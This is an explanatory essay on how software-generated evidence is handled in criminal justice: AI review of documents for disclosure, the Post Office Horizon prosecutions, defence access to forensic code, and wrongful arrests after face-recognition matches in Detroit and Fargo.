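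How many precautions are worth taking with a software-drafted police report depends on the incident. In 2024 Oklahoma City's police used the drafting software Draft One only for minor incidents that did not lead to an arrest. The police in Kennewick, Washington, have bought similar software but not switched it on, partly because they have not decided whether to use it for arrests or only for lesser matters such as theft reports. For a stolen bicycle with no suspect, a checked draft is probably good enough. When an officer's reasons for stopping, searching or using force on someone may be disputed in court, the officer should record them before the software suggests any.

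## How can a person vouch for a review of documents that nobody has read in full?

A police officer can read a drafted statement before signing it, but nobody can read every document in a large fraud investigation. The Home Office says an average fraud case has over 4 million documents, which would take one person about 42 years to read at a minute per document and 1,600 working hours a year. *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (2025), a review by the barrister Jonathan Fisher for the British government, reports that the largest case at the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) has 48 million.

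In England and Wales, a disclosure officer has to examine the material that investigators have kept, alert the prosecutor to anything that may have to go to the defence, and certify that they have done both. This work is slow even for much smaller collections. Fisher describes a City of London Police investigation into a suspected £70 million investment scam, in which staff reviewed almost 11,000 items and wrote about ten lines on each. They signed off the final schedule in 2023, eight years after the investigation began.

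### Ranking and sampling

The SFO plans to make technology-assisted review a routine part of its work, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The software learns from a sample of documents that reviewers have marked as relevant or not. In a case about false invoices, "backdate" and a certain supplier's name might be common in the relevant documents, and "canteen" in the others. The software scores every document in the collection on such features and ranks them.

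Reviewers then read from the top of the ranking. In a version called continuous active learning, the software updates the ranking as they mark more documents. Some newer systems use a language model instead, and reviewers write instructions describing what counts as relevant. Either way, reviewers usually stop when few of the documents they reach are relevant. They then read a random sample of the unread documents to estimate how many relevant ones they missed.

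Suppose reviewers read the top 200,000 of 4,000,000 documents and find that 140,000 are relevant. They then read a random sample of 3,000 from the other 3,800,000 and find six relevant documents. That is 0.2 per cent, so the 3,800,000 probably include about 7,600 relevant documents. The review's recall, meaning the share of all relevant documents that it found, is therefore 140,000 out of roughly 147,600, or about 95 per cent.

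Six is a small number, and another random sample might have contained three or ten. If the true rate were 2.2 relevant documents per 3,000, a sample would contain six or more only 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were 13.1 per 3,000, a sample would contain six or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call the range between these two rates a 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Relevant documents per 3,000 discarded | Relevant documents missed | Recall |
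|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (low end of the interval) | About 2,800 | 98% |
| 6 (as in the sample) | About 7,600 | 95% |
| 13.1 (high end of the interval) | About 16,500 | 89% |

A larger sample would narrow the range. If the reviewers read 12,000 discarded documents and found 24 relevant ones, recall would probably be between 92 and 97 per cent. At a minute per document, the extra reading would take 150 hours, which seems modest for a case of this size.

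The calculation assumes that the people reading the sample recognise every relevant document in it. If they overlooked three, the true count was nine and the estimate of recall falls to 92 per cent. They may be especially likely to overlook relevant documents because they know the software has already rejected everything in the pile. A supervisor could mix in documents from the selected pile without telling the readers which are which.

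The sample of discarded documents also covers only those that entered the review, so it will not contain any that a faulty search missed. In a letter to defendants, the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) admitted that two case teams had not known they needed to account for a punctuation feature in Autonomy, its search software. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the SFO reviewed past Autonomy cases and found nothing that cast doubt on a conviction.

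But in February 2026 the SFO dropped a bribery case against two former executives of London Mining and an alleged fixer. Spotlight on Corruption's *Collapse of major bribery prosecution triggers review of disclosure* (2026) attributes this to new problems with the agency's old disclosure software, and reports that the SFO began reviewing 20 other cases. The Midlands Fraud Forum's *Counter Fraud* (2026) reports that some of the London Mining material may never have been examined. The software that failed was an older search tool, but the newer method, technology-assisted review, would also miss any document that was never loaded into it.

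### The email that clears the accused

Recall counts every relevant document equally, so it is a poor measure of fairness. For example, a director might be accused of approving false invoices, and the discarded documents might include an email he sent that week: "Away until Thursday. Sam has my login if anything needs approving." The software would have ranked the email low because it mentions no invoice or supplier. Even if the review found all 147,600 other relevant documents, missing this one could lead to an innocent man being convicted.

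The random sample is very unlikely to help, because 3,000 documents drawn from 3,800,000 have only about a 1 in 1,270 chance of including that email. Even if they did, the reader might mark it as irrelevant, because its importance depends on the director's defence that somebody else used his account, and he may not have told anyone about that yet. Mondaq similarly says that a system told to look for knowledge of a fraud may find documents containing "scheme" or "fake" and miss a dull email that helps the accused.

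The problem can affect a whole class of documents. Suppose 500 of the relevant documents would help the defence, and 200 of them are in the discarded pile because they do not resemble the documents the reviewers marked at the start. Recall for the documents that matter most is then only 60 per cent, although overall recall is still 95 per cent. A sample of 3,000 would have about an 85 per cent chance of containing none of the 200.

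A review team therefore needs to search separately for material that could help the defence, and to search again when it learns what the defence is. In the director's case, it could look for emails about absences, shared passwords and other people who approved payments. The law already requires prosecutors to keep disclosure under review as a case develops. Software makes repeat searches much easier, because it can re-rank 4 million documents that a team could never reread.

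The accused may also know what to look for. Fisher recommended wider use of metadata schedules, which list details such as a document's author, date, recipients and subject line instead of describing its contents. Software can produce these schedules early and cheaply. The director might spot his own email to Sam in one, although finding one line among millions would be hard without a search tool.

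### Fisher's recommendations

Fisher considered a more radical answer, in which the prosecution would give the defence access to everything and let it search for itself. Lawyers call this "giving the keys to the warehouse". He rejected it because it would require a different philosophy of justice, changes to data protection law and much more public money. It would also leave the job of searching the 4 million documents to a defence firm that might have two lawyers and no review software.

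Fisher proposed keeping the legal test for disclosure and changing how officers apply it. Investigators told him that two officers often disagree about whether the same item meets the test. Software trained on one officer's decisions may therefore give different results from software trained on another's.

Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge who reviewed the criminal courts, made ten further recommendations on disclosure in February 2026. The government responded to both men's recommendations in July, in the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026).

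| Proposal | Government's answer |
|---|---|
| State in the disclosure code that nobody has to review every item by hand (Fisher) | Agreed |
| Allow metadata schedules alongside written descriptions (Fisher) | Agreed |
| Use AI to summarise the items listed on schedules (Leveson) | Pilot it first |
| Give the most complex cases a special hearing on disclosure (Fisher) | Explore a pilot |
| Have an officer certify that the team set up and used the technology properly (Fisher) | Declined, in favour of assurance by the whole organisation |
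| Let the defence propose search terms and see the results (Leveson) | Accepted in principle, with the details still to settle |

The government's most important planned change is to amend the code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 so that officers may use technology to identify relevant material and prosecutors may use it to decide what to disclose. The government described the technology as an aid to professional judgement rather than a substitute for it. For reforms that need legislation, it promised proposals "when parliamentary time allows".

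The police and the Crown Prosecution Service have a joint procedure for using AI in investigations. The government plans to build on it with a protocol that would set expectations for testing, record-keeping and human oversight across all the agencies involved. Eddison-Cook (2026) warns in *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* that defence lawyers may meet the new tools in live cases before the government has finished the code and guidance.

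### For and against

The best argument for the reforms is that the present system often fails too. In 2017, inspectors examined disclosure in 146 Crown Court cases and judged almost a quarter of the schedules "wholly inadequate". Some investigators told Fisher that they had decided not to pursue cases with merit because of the scheduling and redaction involved. These failures harm victims, as well as defendants who wait years for a trial.

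Supporters also expect time savings. The Home Office cites an estimate that officers spent about 532,000 hours in 2022–23 on disclosure work and case files for cases that prosecutors then decided not to pursue. Software might save only some of those hours. Fisher separately proposes writing fewer schedules before charge when the suspect is likely to plead guilty, which would save time without AI. The SFO's director welcomed the government's response. The police chiefs' lead on disclosure praised Fisher's review and said safe and responsible use of technology could make the system more efficient. The SFO and the police would both benefit from a lighter workload.

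Eddison-Cook, who works at a law firm that handles such cases, accepts that the change partly brings the law into line with existing practice, since civil litigators have used these methods for over a decade. But in civil cases the two sides can agree on the method and share the risk that it misses something, whereas here the government is deciding for everyone how much risk to accept. He also doubts that small defence firms, or clients who depend on legal aid, can afford the expertise to question how a model was trained or instructed.

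He finds two of the government's answers particularly worrying together. No named officer will vouch for how the team used the tool, and the defence doesn't yet have a settled right to run its own searches. A lawyer who suspects that the software missed something may not know what to ask for or whom to ask.

The special hearing could help with this. Under Fisher's plan, the prosecution would describe its software to the judge in detail, and the defence would have to identify the issues in dispute, comment on the search methods and suggest further categories to review. The director's lawyers could then say that someone else had used his login. However, a defendant would have to reveal part of his case to get a better search, and would risk adverse consequences if he refused to take part. Many defence lawyers will dislike this, but it is hard to see how anyone could search well for material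 supporting a defence that nobody has mentioned.

### PoliceAI's summaries

PoliceAI, the new national centre for AI in policing, will pilot tools that summarise digital material. The Home Office hopes to extend them to every police force in 2027. It has also promised to validate any tool in operational conditions before wider use, so there would be little time to fix one that performs badly.

A prosecutor has to be able to decide from a schedule entry whether to open the document. A summary can be inadequate for this even if it contains no invented detail of the kind that has appeared in drafted statements. For example, "Director tells a colleague he is away until Thursday" is an accurate summary of the email about the login, but it omits the login, which is the only part that matters.

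Checking whether summaries are accurate is therefore not enough. The pilots could take documents that proved important in finished cases, mix them with routine ones, and ask prosecutors who don't know the cases to decide from the summaries which documents to open. A second group could do the same with descriptions written by officers. If the group using AI summaries missed fewer important documents, that would be a strong reason to adopt the summaries, especially given how bad many existing schedules are.

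### What the disclosure officer can sign

The government declined personal certification because the police and other agencies had concerns about it. Their concerns are reasonable, since a disclosure officer cannot inspect a commercial model and her signature on its design would be worthless. But assurance by the organisation also has limits, because an agency can test its software thoroughly and still have a team that uses it wrongly, as with the SFO teams that didn't know about the punctuation feature. It would make more sense for the agency to vouch for the software and the officer to vouch for how her team used it.

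The person vouching for the review should be able to explain which phones, accounts and servers the documents came from, and what the team excluded before the review began. She should know who marked the training documents or wrote the instructions, what they were told to look for, and why the reviewers stopped reading where they did. She should also be able to describe how the team sampled the discarded documents and what it did about any relevant ones it found.

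In the invented case, she could truthfully sign something like this: "I have not read every document. My team read the 200,000 the software ranked highest. We also read a random sample of 3,000 of the rest and found six relevant documents, none of which met the test for disclosure. We estimate that between 2,800 and 16,500 relevant documents remain unread. We searched separately for material that might assist the defence, using the attached list of terms."

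A court can question every sentence of that statement, and the director's lawyers can see from the list that nobody searched for "login". Once they explain his defence, the officer should run that search and sign a new statement that includes the result.

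## What must the defence receive to test the output?

The director's lawyers could check a list of search terms for gaps. Over about 15 years, British courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices, and most of those defendants had no such list.

### The Horizon prosecutions

In 1999 the state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, entered every sale and payment. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have, and reported a shortfall if the subpostmaster counted less. The Post Office treated the shortfall as money the subpostmaster owed, and often prosecuted the subpostmaster for theft or false accounting. It brought these cases itself, so no police officer or Crown prosecutor had to look at the evidence first.

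A subpostmaster could recount the cash but could not check Horizon's figure. If the system recorded one £1,000 cash delivery twice, the branch would appear to be £1,000 short even though nobody had taken any money.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the prosecution to show that a computer had been working properly. When the Law Commission consulted in 1995 on dropping this rule, the Post Office called the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage*. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and courts have since presumed that computers work. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty. The prosecution must then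 prove that the software was working.

That burden was hard to meet because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of faults. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* says the Post Office knew of bugs that a subpostmaster would not have noticed, and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. The Conservative peer Lord Arbuthnot told the House of Lords that Fujitsu also had an office that altered subpostmasters' balances (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions*). If Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts, a shortfall was much weaker evidence against the subpostmaster.

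Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers asked several times for Horizon's error records, but the judge let the trial go ahead without most of them. A report on another bug reached the Post Office's legal department days before the trial, and the defence never saw it. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison when she was eight weeks pregnant.

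Solicitors Journal counts more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, while Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900. The higher figure appears to include cases that other prosecutors brought using Horizon data. Before Horizon, courts convicted about six subpostmasters or staff a year.

A civil case brought by 555 subpostmasters against the Post Office finally exposed the faults. Their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. In 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the Earth is flat", according to Computer Weekly's *The barristers that broke their backs to break the Post Office's shield*. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, largely because of the failures of investigation and disclosure. By May 2022 the total had reached 73. At that rate many victims would have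 died before a court heard their appeals, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed most of the remaining convictions at once.

### Reforming the presumption

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still suitable. It proposed to cover output that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or an automated fraud alert, and to exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It would also exclude breathalyser readings and reports of data that police extracted from phones. The last exclusion is questionable, because extraction software often has to decode damaged or deleted data before anyone can read it.

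One option is to bring back section 69. John Bartlett, the Post Office's head of investigations, expects police to return to something like it, according to Computer Weekly's *Change to rules on computer evidence will be an 'outcome'*. But it was easier to satisfy than it looks. In *R v Shephard* (1993) the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills had been working. A Fujitsu employee could have said that Horizon was working, and a court might well have believed it.

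Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have abolished the presumption. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that computer evidence would have been admissible if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) supported an earlier version of the amendment.

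Successive ministers had resisted such changes, arguing that almost every criminal case involves a computer, so a stricter rule could cause delays. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* quotes two of them. Their concern mostly doesn't apply to the amendment, because most computer evidence would go unchallenged. Arbuthnot added that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and their courts still function.

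Deciding what counts as a challenge is harder. If a bare denial is enough, every driver accused of speeding can demand proof that the camera worked. But requiring the defendant to identify a fault first would not help people in Misra's position. A sensible rule would let defendants see the records before they have to identify a specific fault.

In March 2026 Lord Keen, speaking for the Conservatives, was still asking what had resulted from the call for evidence. Arbuthnot had left a meeting with the minister believing she wanted to change the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of the statute. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment, and the bill received Royal Assent on 29 April, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026).

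New procedure rules may not be enough to remove the presumption that computers work correctly. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) contain no item on computer evidence, but they record the committee's view that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, which is a matter for the common law. If the same is true of computer evidence, the committee could make prosecutors disclose more, but only judges or Parliament could remove the presumption.

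### What a usable record contains

The defence needs enough information to find out whether something went wrong, whoever has the burden of proof. In the London shop theft, a useful record of the face search would contain the following items.

| Item | What the defence can ask |
|---|---|
| The original still and any edited copy | Did someone sharpen or alter the face before the search? |
| Software version and settings | Did anyone test this version, and would other settings change the result? |
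| Threshold | Did the operator lower it after a first search found nobody? |
| Full candidate list, with scores | Who else resembled the thief as closely? |
| Rejected candidates, with reasons | Did the operator judge the defendant by the same standard? |
| The analyst's notes before and after she saw the match | Did her description of the thief change to fit the defendant? |
| Validation results | How often is the software wrong with images this poor? |
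| Known faults, and a log of who changed what | Could a bug or a later edit explain the result? |

The defence needs the full candidate list from a face recognition search, with the scores and the operator's reasons for rejecting the other candidates. The list might give the defendant a score of 0.83 and another man 0.82, and the operator might have rejected the other man because of a scar. If the still used for the search is too blurred to show a scar, that was a bad reason, and the defence can ask why the police never checked where he was at the time of the crime. The other people on the list have a claim to privacy, but a court can limit who sees their names.

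The record also has to allow someone else to repeat the search. Police add and delete photographs in the library all the time, so the same still might produce a different list a year later. The force should save the original results and note which version of the library it searched.

Poor records also cause problems on appeal. Before Horizon, some subpostmasters used an accounting program called Capture, and the body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice has sent two Capture convictions to the Court of Appeal. Flinders reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the Post Office is opposing appeals in Capture cases, partly because it is unclear how far the prosecutions relied on the program. An advisory board on compensation calls this opposition unjust. The parties would have much less to dispute if the original files had recorded what each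 prosecution took from Capture.

### Disputes over access

Courts have disagreed about how much of such a record a defendant is entitled to. Eric Loomis, who received six years in prison in Wisconsin, argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS risk score without knowing how the company had weighted his answers. In *State v. Loomis* the state's highest court replied that he could check the answers, and that the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence. Checking the answers let Loomis correct a wrong fact, but not show that the formula gave a correct fact too much weight. The court did require reports containing the score to warn judges that the method was secret.

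New Jersey's appeals court went further in *State v. Pickett* (2021), a murder case in which the prosecution relied on the DNA program TrueAllele. The company that makes the program had offered to let a defence expert read the source code if the expert accepted its terms, including liability of $1 million if anything leaked. It also said that the program had about 170,000 lines and that reading them all would take eight and a half years. The court ordered access under a protective order, which limits who may see material and what they may do with it. It reasoned that the judge could not decide whether the program was reliable if only the company's side had examined it. Unlike in *Loomis*, the prosecution wanted to use the program's result to prove guilt.

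The same court considered an investigative lead in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). New Jersey police investigating an armed robbery had sent an image to the New York Police Department, whose face search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked his photograph. His lawyers asked which software the police had used, how often it made mistakes, whether anyone had edited the image, and who else the search had returned. The court ordered the state to provide this information, although the prosecution did not plan to show the match to the jury. This is the right approach to face searches, which can return lookalikes, because the defence cannot explain why a sincere witness might be wrong without knowing how the police chose the photograph.

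In November 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the case of a driver in Bavaria who had asked for data from the device that measured his speed. German courts accept a reading from an approved device unless the driver points to a specific error, which is close to the English presumption. The Constitutional Court left that practice in place but held that a fair trial entitles the driver to relevant information that the authorities hold outside the case file, if he asks in time. He can use that information to look for a specific error.

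This right covers only information that exists. Some speed cameras delete their raw measurements, and in 2023 the same court rejected complaints from drivers who argued that the devices should have to store them. A manufacturer can therefore prevent a challenge by designing a device that doesn't store its raw measurements.

### Cybercheck

Cybercheck, a program made by the Canadian company Global Intelligence, kept very little data. The company says the program searches public sources online, links a suspect's email addresses and social media accounts into a "cyber profile", and works out where the suspect's devices were. Police supplied the details of a crime and received a report that placed someone at the scene, with a percentage for its accuracy.

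Adam Mosher, the company's founder, testified in at least two murder trials in Akron, Ohio, that ended in convictions. He presented the program's conclusions and answered questions about them, but he said the program did not keep the data behind its results, so nobody could repeat a search or look at what it had found. Outside specialists also doubted that public sources could show which wireless networks a phone had connected to months earlier.

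In a later Akron case, the defence had two reports to compare. Lawyers for Philip Mendoza, who was accused of murder, said the first placed him at the scene on 20 August 2020, eighteen days after the shooting, and the second corrected the date but left the other details the same. If the program had really found a device at the scene, its saved data would have shown the day, which could have helped establish whether the wrong date was a typing error. The prosecution withdrew the reports after the defence asked for the source code.

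Another Ohio judge excluded Cybercheck's findings when Mosher refused to reveal how the program worked. A judge in New York excluded them because prosecutors had not shown that the method was reliable or generally accepted. The earlier juries had heard similar evidence, so whether it was admitted seems to have depended on how hard the defence pressed for the basis of the results.

### Trade secrets and police methods

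Companies that sell forensic software say competitors could copy their code if it became public. The concern is legitimate, but a defence expert is rarely a competitor, and judges in commercial disputes routinely let one company's experts examine another's secrets under a protective order. Rebecca Wexler, a law professor at Berkeley, has argued that trade secrets should get no stronger protection in criminal cases. It would be odd to give a defendant facing life in prison less access to code than a company gets in a dispute with a rival over money.

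Police secrecy is better justified in some cases. If a bank's fraud tool ignores payments under £900, publishing that figure would help criminals avoid detection. In England and Wales, a judge can let the prosecution withhold sensitive material in the public interest. If the trial would be unfair without that material, the prosecution must disclose it or drop the case. The prosecution can often disclose a threshold to the defence lawyer alone, although this puts her in the awkward position of keeping it from her client.

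Protective orders are quick to arrange and fit the individual case, but what one expert learns may not reach the next defendant. Independent testing helps everyone because a laboratory with no stake in the product can measure the product's errors and publish the results, but it may not explain an odd result in a particular case.

Publishing the code lets anyone look for mistakes. In 2016 a federal judge in New York ordered the city's DNA laboratory to show a defence expert the code of its program, FST. The expert found that the program discarded some data in certain circumstances, which the laboratory had not disclosed. The code became public the following year. Some DNA programs, such as EuroForMix, have had public code from the start, so this kind of software does not have to be secret.

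The code of a face-matching network would reveal much less. The defence would usually gain more from running the program on the original still, an unedited copy and photographs of other people. A court could reasonably order that the defence be allowed to do this in most cases, require independent tests in all cases, and order access to the code when the method is disputed or the tests show something unexpected.

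### Time and experts

Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people who work in American public defence, most of them lawyers for defendants who cannot afford one. The interviews show how a defendant can have a right to information and get little from it. They cannot show how common each problem is, and they did not include prosecutors, judges or laboratories.

Some lawyers did not know that software was involved. Police reports mentioned an eyewitness but left out the face search that came first. In DNA cases, the laboratory's report might contain a likelihood ratio without naming the program that calculated it, and a lawyer who did not recognise that kind of number would not know to ask about the software. Other lawyers asked for records that did not exist. One had dealt with a face-search system that returned about 200 results, but officers were only required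 to keep a screenshot of the first eight. Another asked a company for its bug reports and learned that it had none.

Getting the information could also create problems. A strict reading of one company's confidentiality agreement would bar an expert who found a fault from telling the court without the company's permission. Some defenders wanted a laboratory to rerun a DNA program with different assumptions about whose DNA was in the sample, but feared the laboratory would tell the prosecutor, revealing their strategy. Laboratories could avoid this by routinely running the obvious alternatives and reporting all the results.

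Several lawyers had seen prosecutors withdraw the evidence or offer a better plea deal just as a judge was about to allow a serious challenge. This usually helped the client, whose interests a lawyer has to put first. But no court ruled on the software, so the next defendant had to start the challenge again. A prosecutor may also have good reasons to withdraw evidence, such as saving time when the rest of the case is strong.

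All the public defenders said they needed experts to explain the software to judges and jurors. Many people with the right knowledge work for the companies or the government, and the few independent experts are overworked. In one area, experts had to wait until the end of the case for the court to pay them. The client may be in jail during the case, and each further request for records can prolong their stay.

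Jin and Salehi also cite a 2019 report which said that public defenders in New Orleans had until recently handled so many minor cases that they had about seven minutes for each client. Even a perfect record would be of little use to a lawyer with so little time. One defender said that having experts in the office made a huge difference, because they could tell her almost at once whether an argument would work. Most offices cannot afford them. A cheaper improvement, which one state has already made, is to let defence lawyers ask the judge to fund an expert without the prosecutor present, so that they do not have to reveal what they hope the expert will find.

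## Who answers when the output is wrong?

A person wrongly identified by a face search may spend months in jail before a defence lawyer finds the mistake. Police in the United States have wrongly arrested at least 14 people after relying on false matches, according to an ACLU count reported by BridgeDetroit. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* includes arrests in Phoenix, New York and Orlando since October 2024. The count and the list cover only cases that became public, so the true number is probably higher. Court papers and police statements show who could have prevented two of the arrests.

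### Robert Williams

The case against Robert Williams began when five watches disappeared from a Shinola shop in Detroit in October 2018. According to the city police's own *Facial Recognition Technology Policy Review* (2024), Detective Levan Adams asked in March 2019 for a face search based on the shop's video. The request went to the Michigan State Police because Detroit had no trained examiner on duty that day.

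Jennifer Coulson, the state examiner who ran the search, described it in *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2023). One algorithm returned 243 faces, with Williams ninth. Another returned 243 faces without him, and a search of an FBI database returned nothing. Coulson knew the second algorithm had missed him but did nothing with that information. She compared his features with those of the man in the video and chose him as a "viable candidate", meaning someone the police should look into. A senior colleague reviewed her choice and agreed, but received only the report on Williams, without the other candidates.

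The matching photograph came from an expired driving licence, according to ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The state's database also holds current licences, but Coulson could not recall checking it for other pictures of Williams. Checking would have been a useful test, because if Williams had been the thief, his other photographs should also have resembled the man in the video.

Because the match was only a lead, the Detroit police still had to find out whether Williams was involved in the theft. Donald Bussa, who took over the case in May 2019, could have interviewed him or asked where he was that day. Shinola did not want to insist that its employees appear in court, and the store manager missed an appointment to look at photographs. The police then showed the photographs to the security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. Bussa left that fact out of his report to the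 prosecutor's office, which authorised a warrant in August.

Officers arrested Williams at home in January 2020, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. Bussa was on leave at the time. When he returned and watched a recording of his colleagues questioning Williams, he concluded that Williams was not the man in the shop and immediately told the prosecutor. The case ended ten days later. Bussa found the mistake without knowing anything about the algorithm, by making a comparison the police could have made before the arrest.

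Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The police chief blamed "shoddy investigative work" by his own staff (ClickOnDetroit, 2020, *‘Shoddy investigative work’*). The mayor said the county prosecutor "does not feel good" about her office's initial review either (Michigan Public, 2020).

Williams's lawyers hired Perry Tarrant, a former assistant police chief, as an expert witness. *Police Practices and Training Expert Report of Perry Tarrant* (2023) lists official reprimands for Adams and Captain Rodney Cox. Tarrant criticised the department for not holding either Bussa or the lieutenant who had assigned the case accountable. Bussa testified that he still believed his actions were appropriate.

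### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from one of her fake identity cards through Clearview AI, which compares faces with pictures collected from the internet. The search returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee.

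The Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the banks' surveillance pictures, as their chief at the time admitted in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. A fraudster can put anyone's photo on a fake card, so even a correct match would not have shown who was using the card. The detectives needed to compare Lipps with the woman in the banks and find out where Lipps was on the days of the thefts.

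Lipps alleges that the lead detective, Lucas Heck, obtained a warrant without corroborating the match, and that she looked nothing like the woman in the surveillance pictures. She also claims that a West Fargo investigator reviewed the same lead and decided not to seek a warrant. Fargo denies that Heck failed to investigate further, and says its officers used face recognition alongside other methods.

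Officers arrested Lipps in July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent nearly six months in custody, although part of her time in Tennessee also involved unrelated probation violations, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. This time the defence found the error, when her lawyer produced bank records indicating that she had been in Tennessee during the thefts. She was released around Christmas Eve.

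Lipps is suing Heck and the city for $10 million, and no court has yet ruled on her claims. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* describes the city's reply. Fargo acknowledges that it had no written policy on face recognition and did not train its officers in it, but it denies breaking the law and says any fault lies with Lipps or with others outside its control. The police have stopped using results from West Fargo's system and increased their oversight of face recognition leads. It is unclear whether they disciplined anyone.

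### The Detroit settlement

Williams's lawsuit ended in June 2024 with a settlement in which Detroit admitted no liability but accepted detailed rules, several of which address specific failures in his case. *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) contains the full text of the settlement.

| What happened to Williams | What the rules now require |
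|---|---|
| Police searched for a shoplifter's face | Police may search only in cases of serious violent crime or first-degree home invasion |
| The examiner could not recall looking for his other photographs | The report must say how many the database holds and when each was taken |
| The line-up rested on the match alone | A supervisor must first confirm that there is reliable independent evidence against the suspect |
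| The witness had seen only a video | Only someone who saw the offender in person may view a line-up |
| The warrant rested on the match and the line-up | Police need further independent evidence, and two commanders must approve the request in writing |

The last rule closes a loophole in Detroit's policy, which had said since 2019 that a match could not be the sole basis for an arrest. In 2023 the police still wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another face search. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) explains that in each known Detroit case, the police had put the person the software found in a photo line-up. An officer could then treat the witness's choice as a second piece of evidence, even though the software had picked the suspect for looking like the offender.

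The person who runs a line-up must not know who the suspect is and must show the photographs one at a time. The witness must record how confident she is, and nobody may tell her about the face search. The line-up cannot include the photograph from the search. But a different photograph of the same person still shows the likeness, so the requirement for independent evidence matters more.

When charges follow a search, the prosecutor must receive the reports on it, which describe the quality of the image and any changes to it. The form for these reports does not appear to include where the suspect ranked in the results, or whether another algorithm failed to return him. Both would have been warning signs in Williams's case.

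An officer who breaks the face-recognition rules faces dismissal. The city also had to audit arrests and warrants that followed face-recognition leads between 2017 and August 2023, and tell the prosecutor about any that lacked independent evidence. Until June 2028, a federal court can enforce the agreement and the police cannot propose weakening its protections.

The police have used face recognition much less since the settlement. They ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, 91 per cent fewer than in 2023. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) records that only one of the nine produced a lead and none broke the policy. The department attributes the decrease to the stricter rules.

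Fewer searches give the police fewer chances to arrest the wrong person, but these figures cannot show whether the police investigate the remaining leads better. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how often face recognition has led to an arrest or conviction. It had finished the audit but could not immediately supply a summary. That audit could show how many earlier arrests lacked independent evidence, which would be more informative about the old system than the number of searches.

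### What each person controls

Williams sued Bussa, the city and the police chief, and Lipps has sued Heck and the city. Neither sued the company that made the software, the agency that ran the search or the prosecutor. American law makes some of these people and organisations much easier to hold responsible than others.

| | Controls | Possible consequences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Accuracy, default settings, warnings | Lawsuits over the contract or a defective product | The vendor can say it warned police not to rely on a match |
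| Police agency | Choice of tool, policy, training, staffing | Damages, court orders | A city does not pay merely because it employs the officer |
| Examiner | Which candidate to send to the detective | Discipline, lawsuit | Qualified immunity, and the examiner supplied only a lead |
| Detective | Further investigation, line-up, warrant request | Discipline, lawsuit, prosecution for deliberate lies | Qualified immunity |
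| Supervisor | Approval, workload | Discipline, lawsuit over his or her own conduct | A supervisor is not automatically liable for a subordinate's mistake |
| Prosecutor | Whether to charge | Professional discipline, losing an election | Absolute immunity for the decision to charge |

Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that the law had already clearly established. In *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an officer who obtains a warrant from a judge can still be liable if a reasonably well-trained officer would have known that he lacked probable cause. The judge's signature helps the officer because courts treat it as a sign that he acted reasonably. It helps much less if he misled the judge, and Williams alleged that Bussa had done so by leaving out facts about the match and the line-up.

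A city has no qualified immunity, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), it is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. A failure to train its officers can count as such a policy. Fargo's admission about training may help Lipps, although she would have to show that the city was deliberately indifferent to the risk and that better training would have prevented her arrest.

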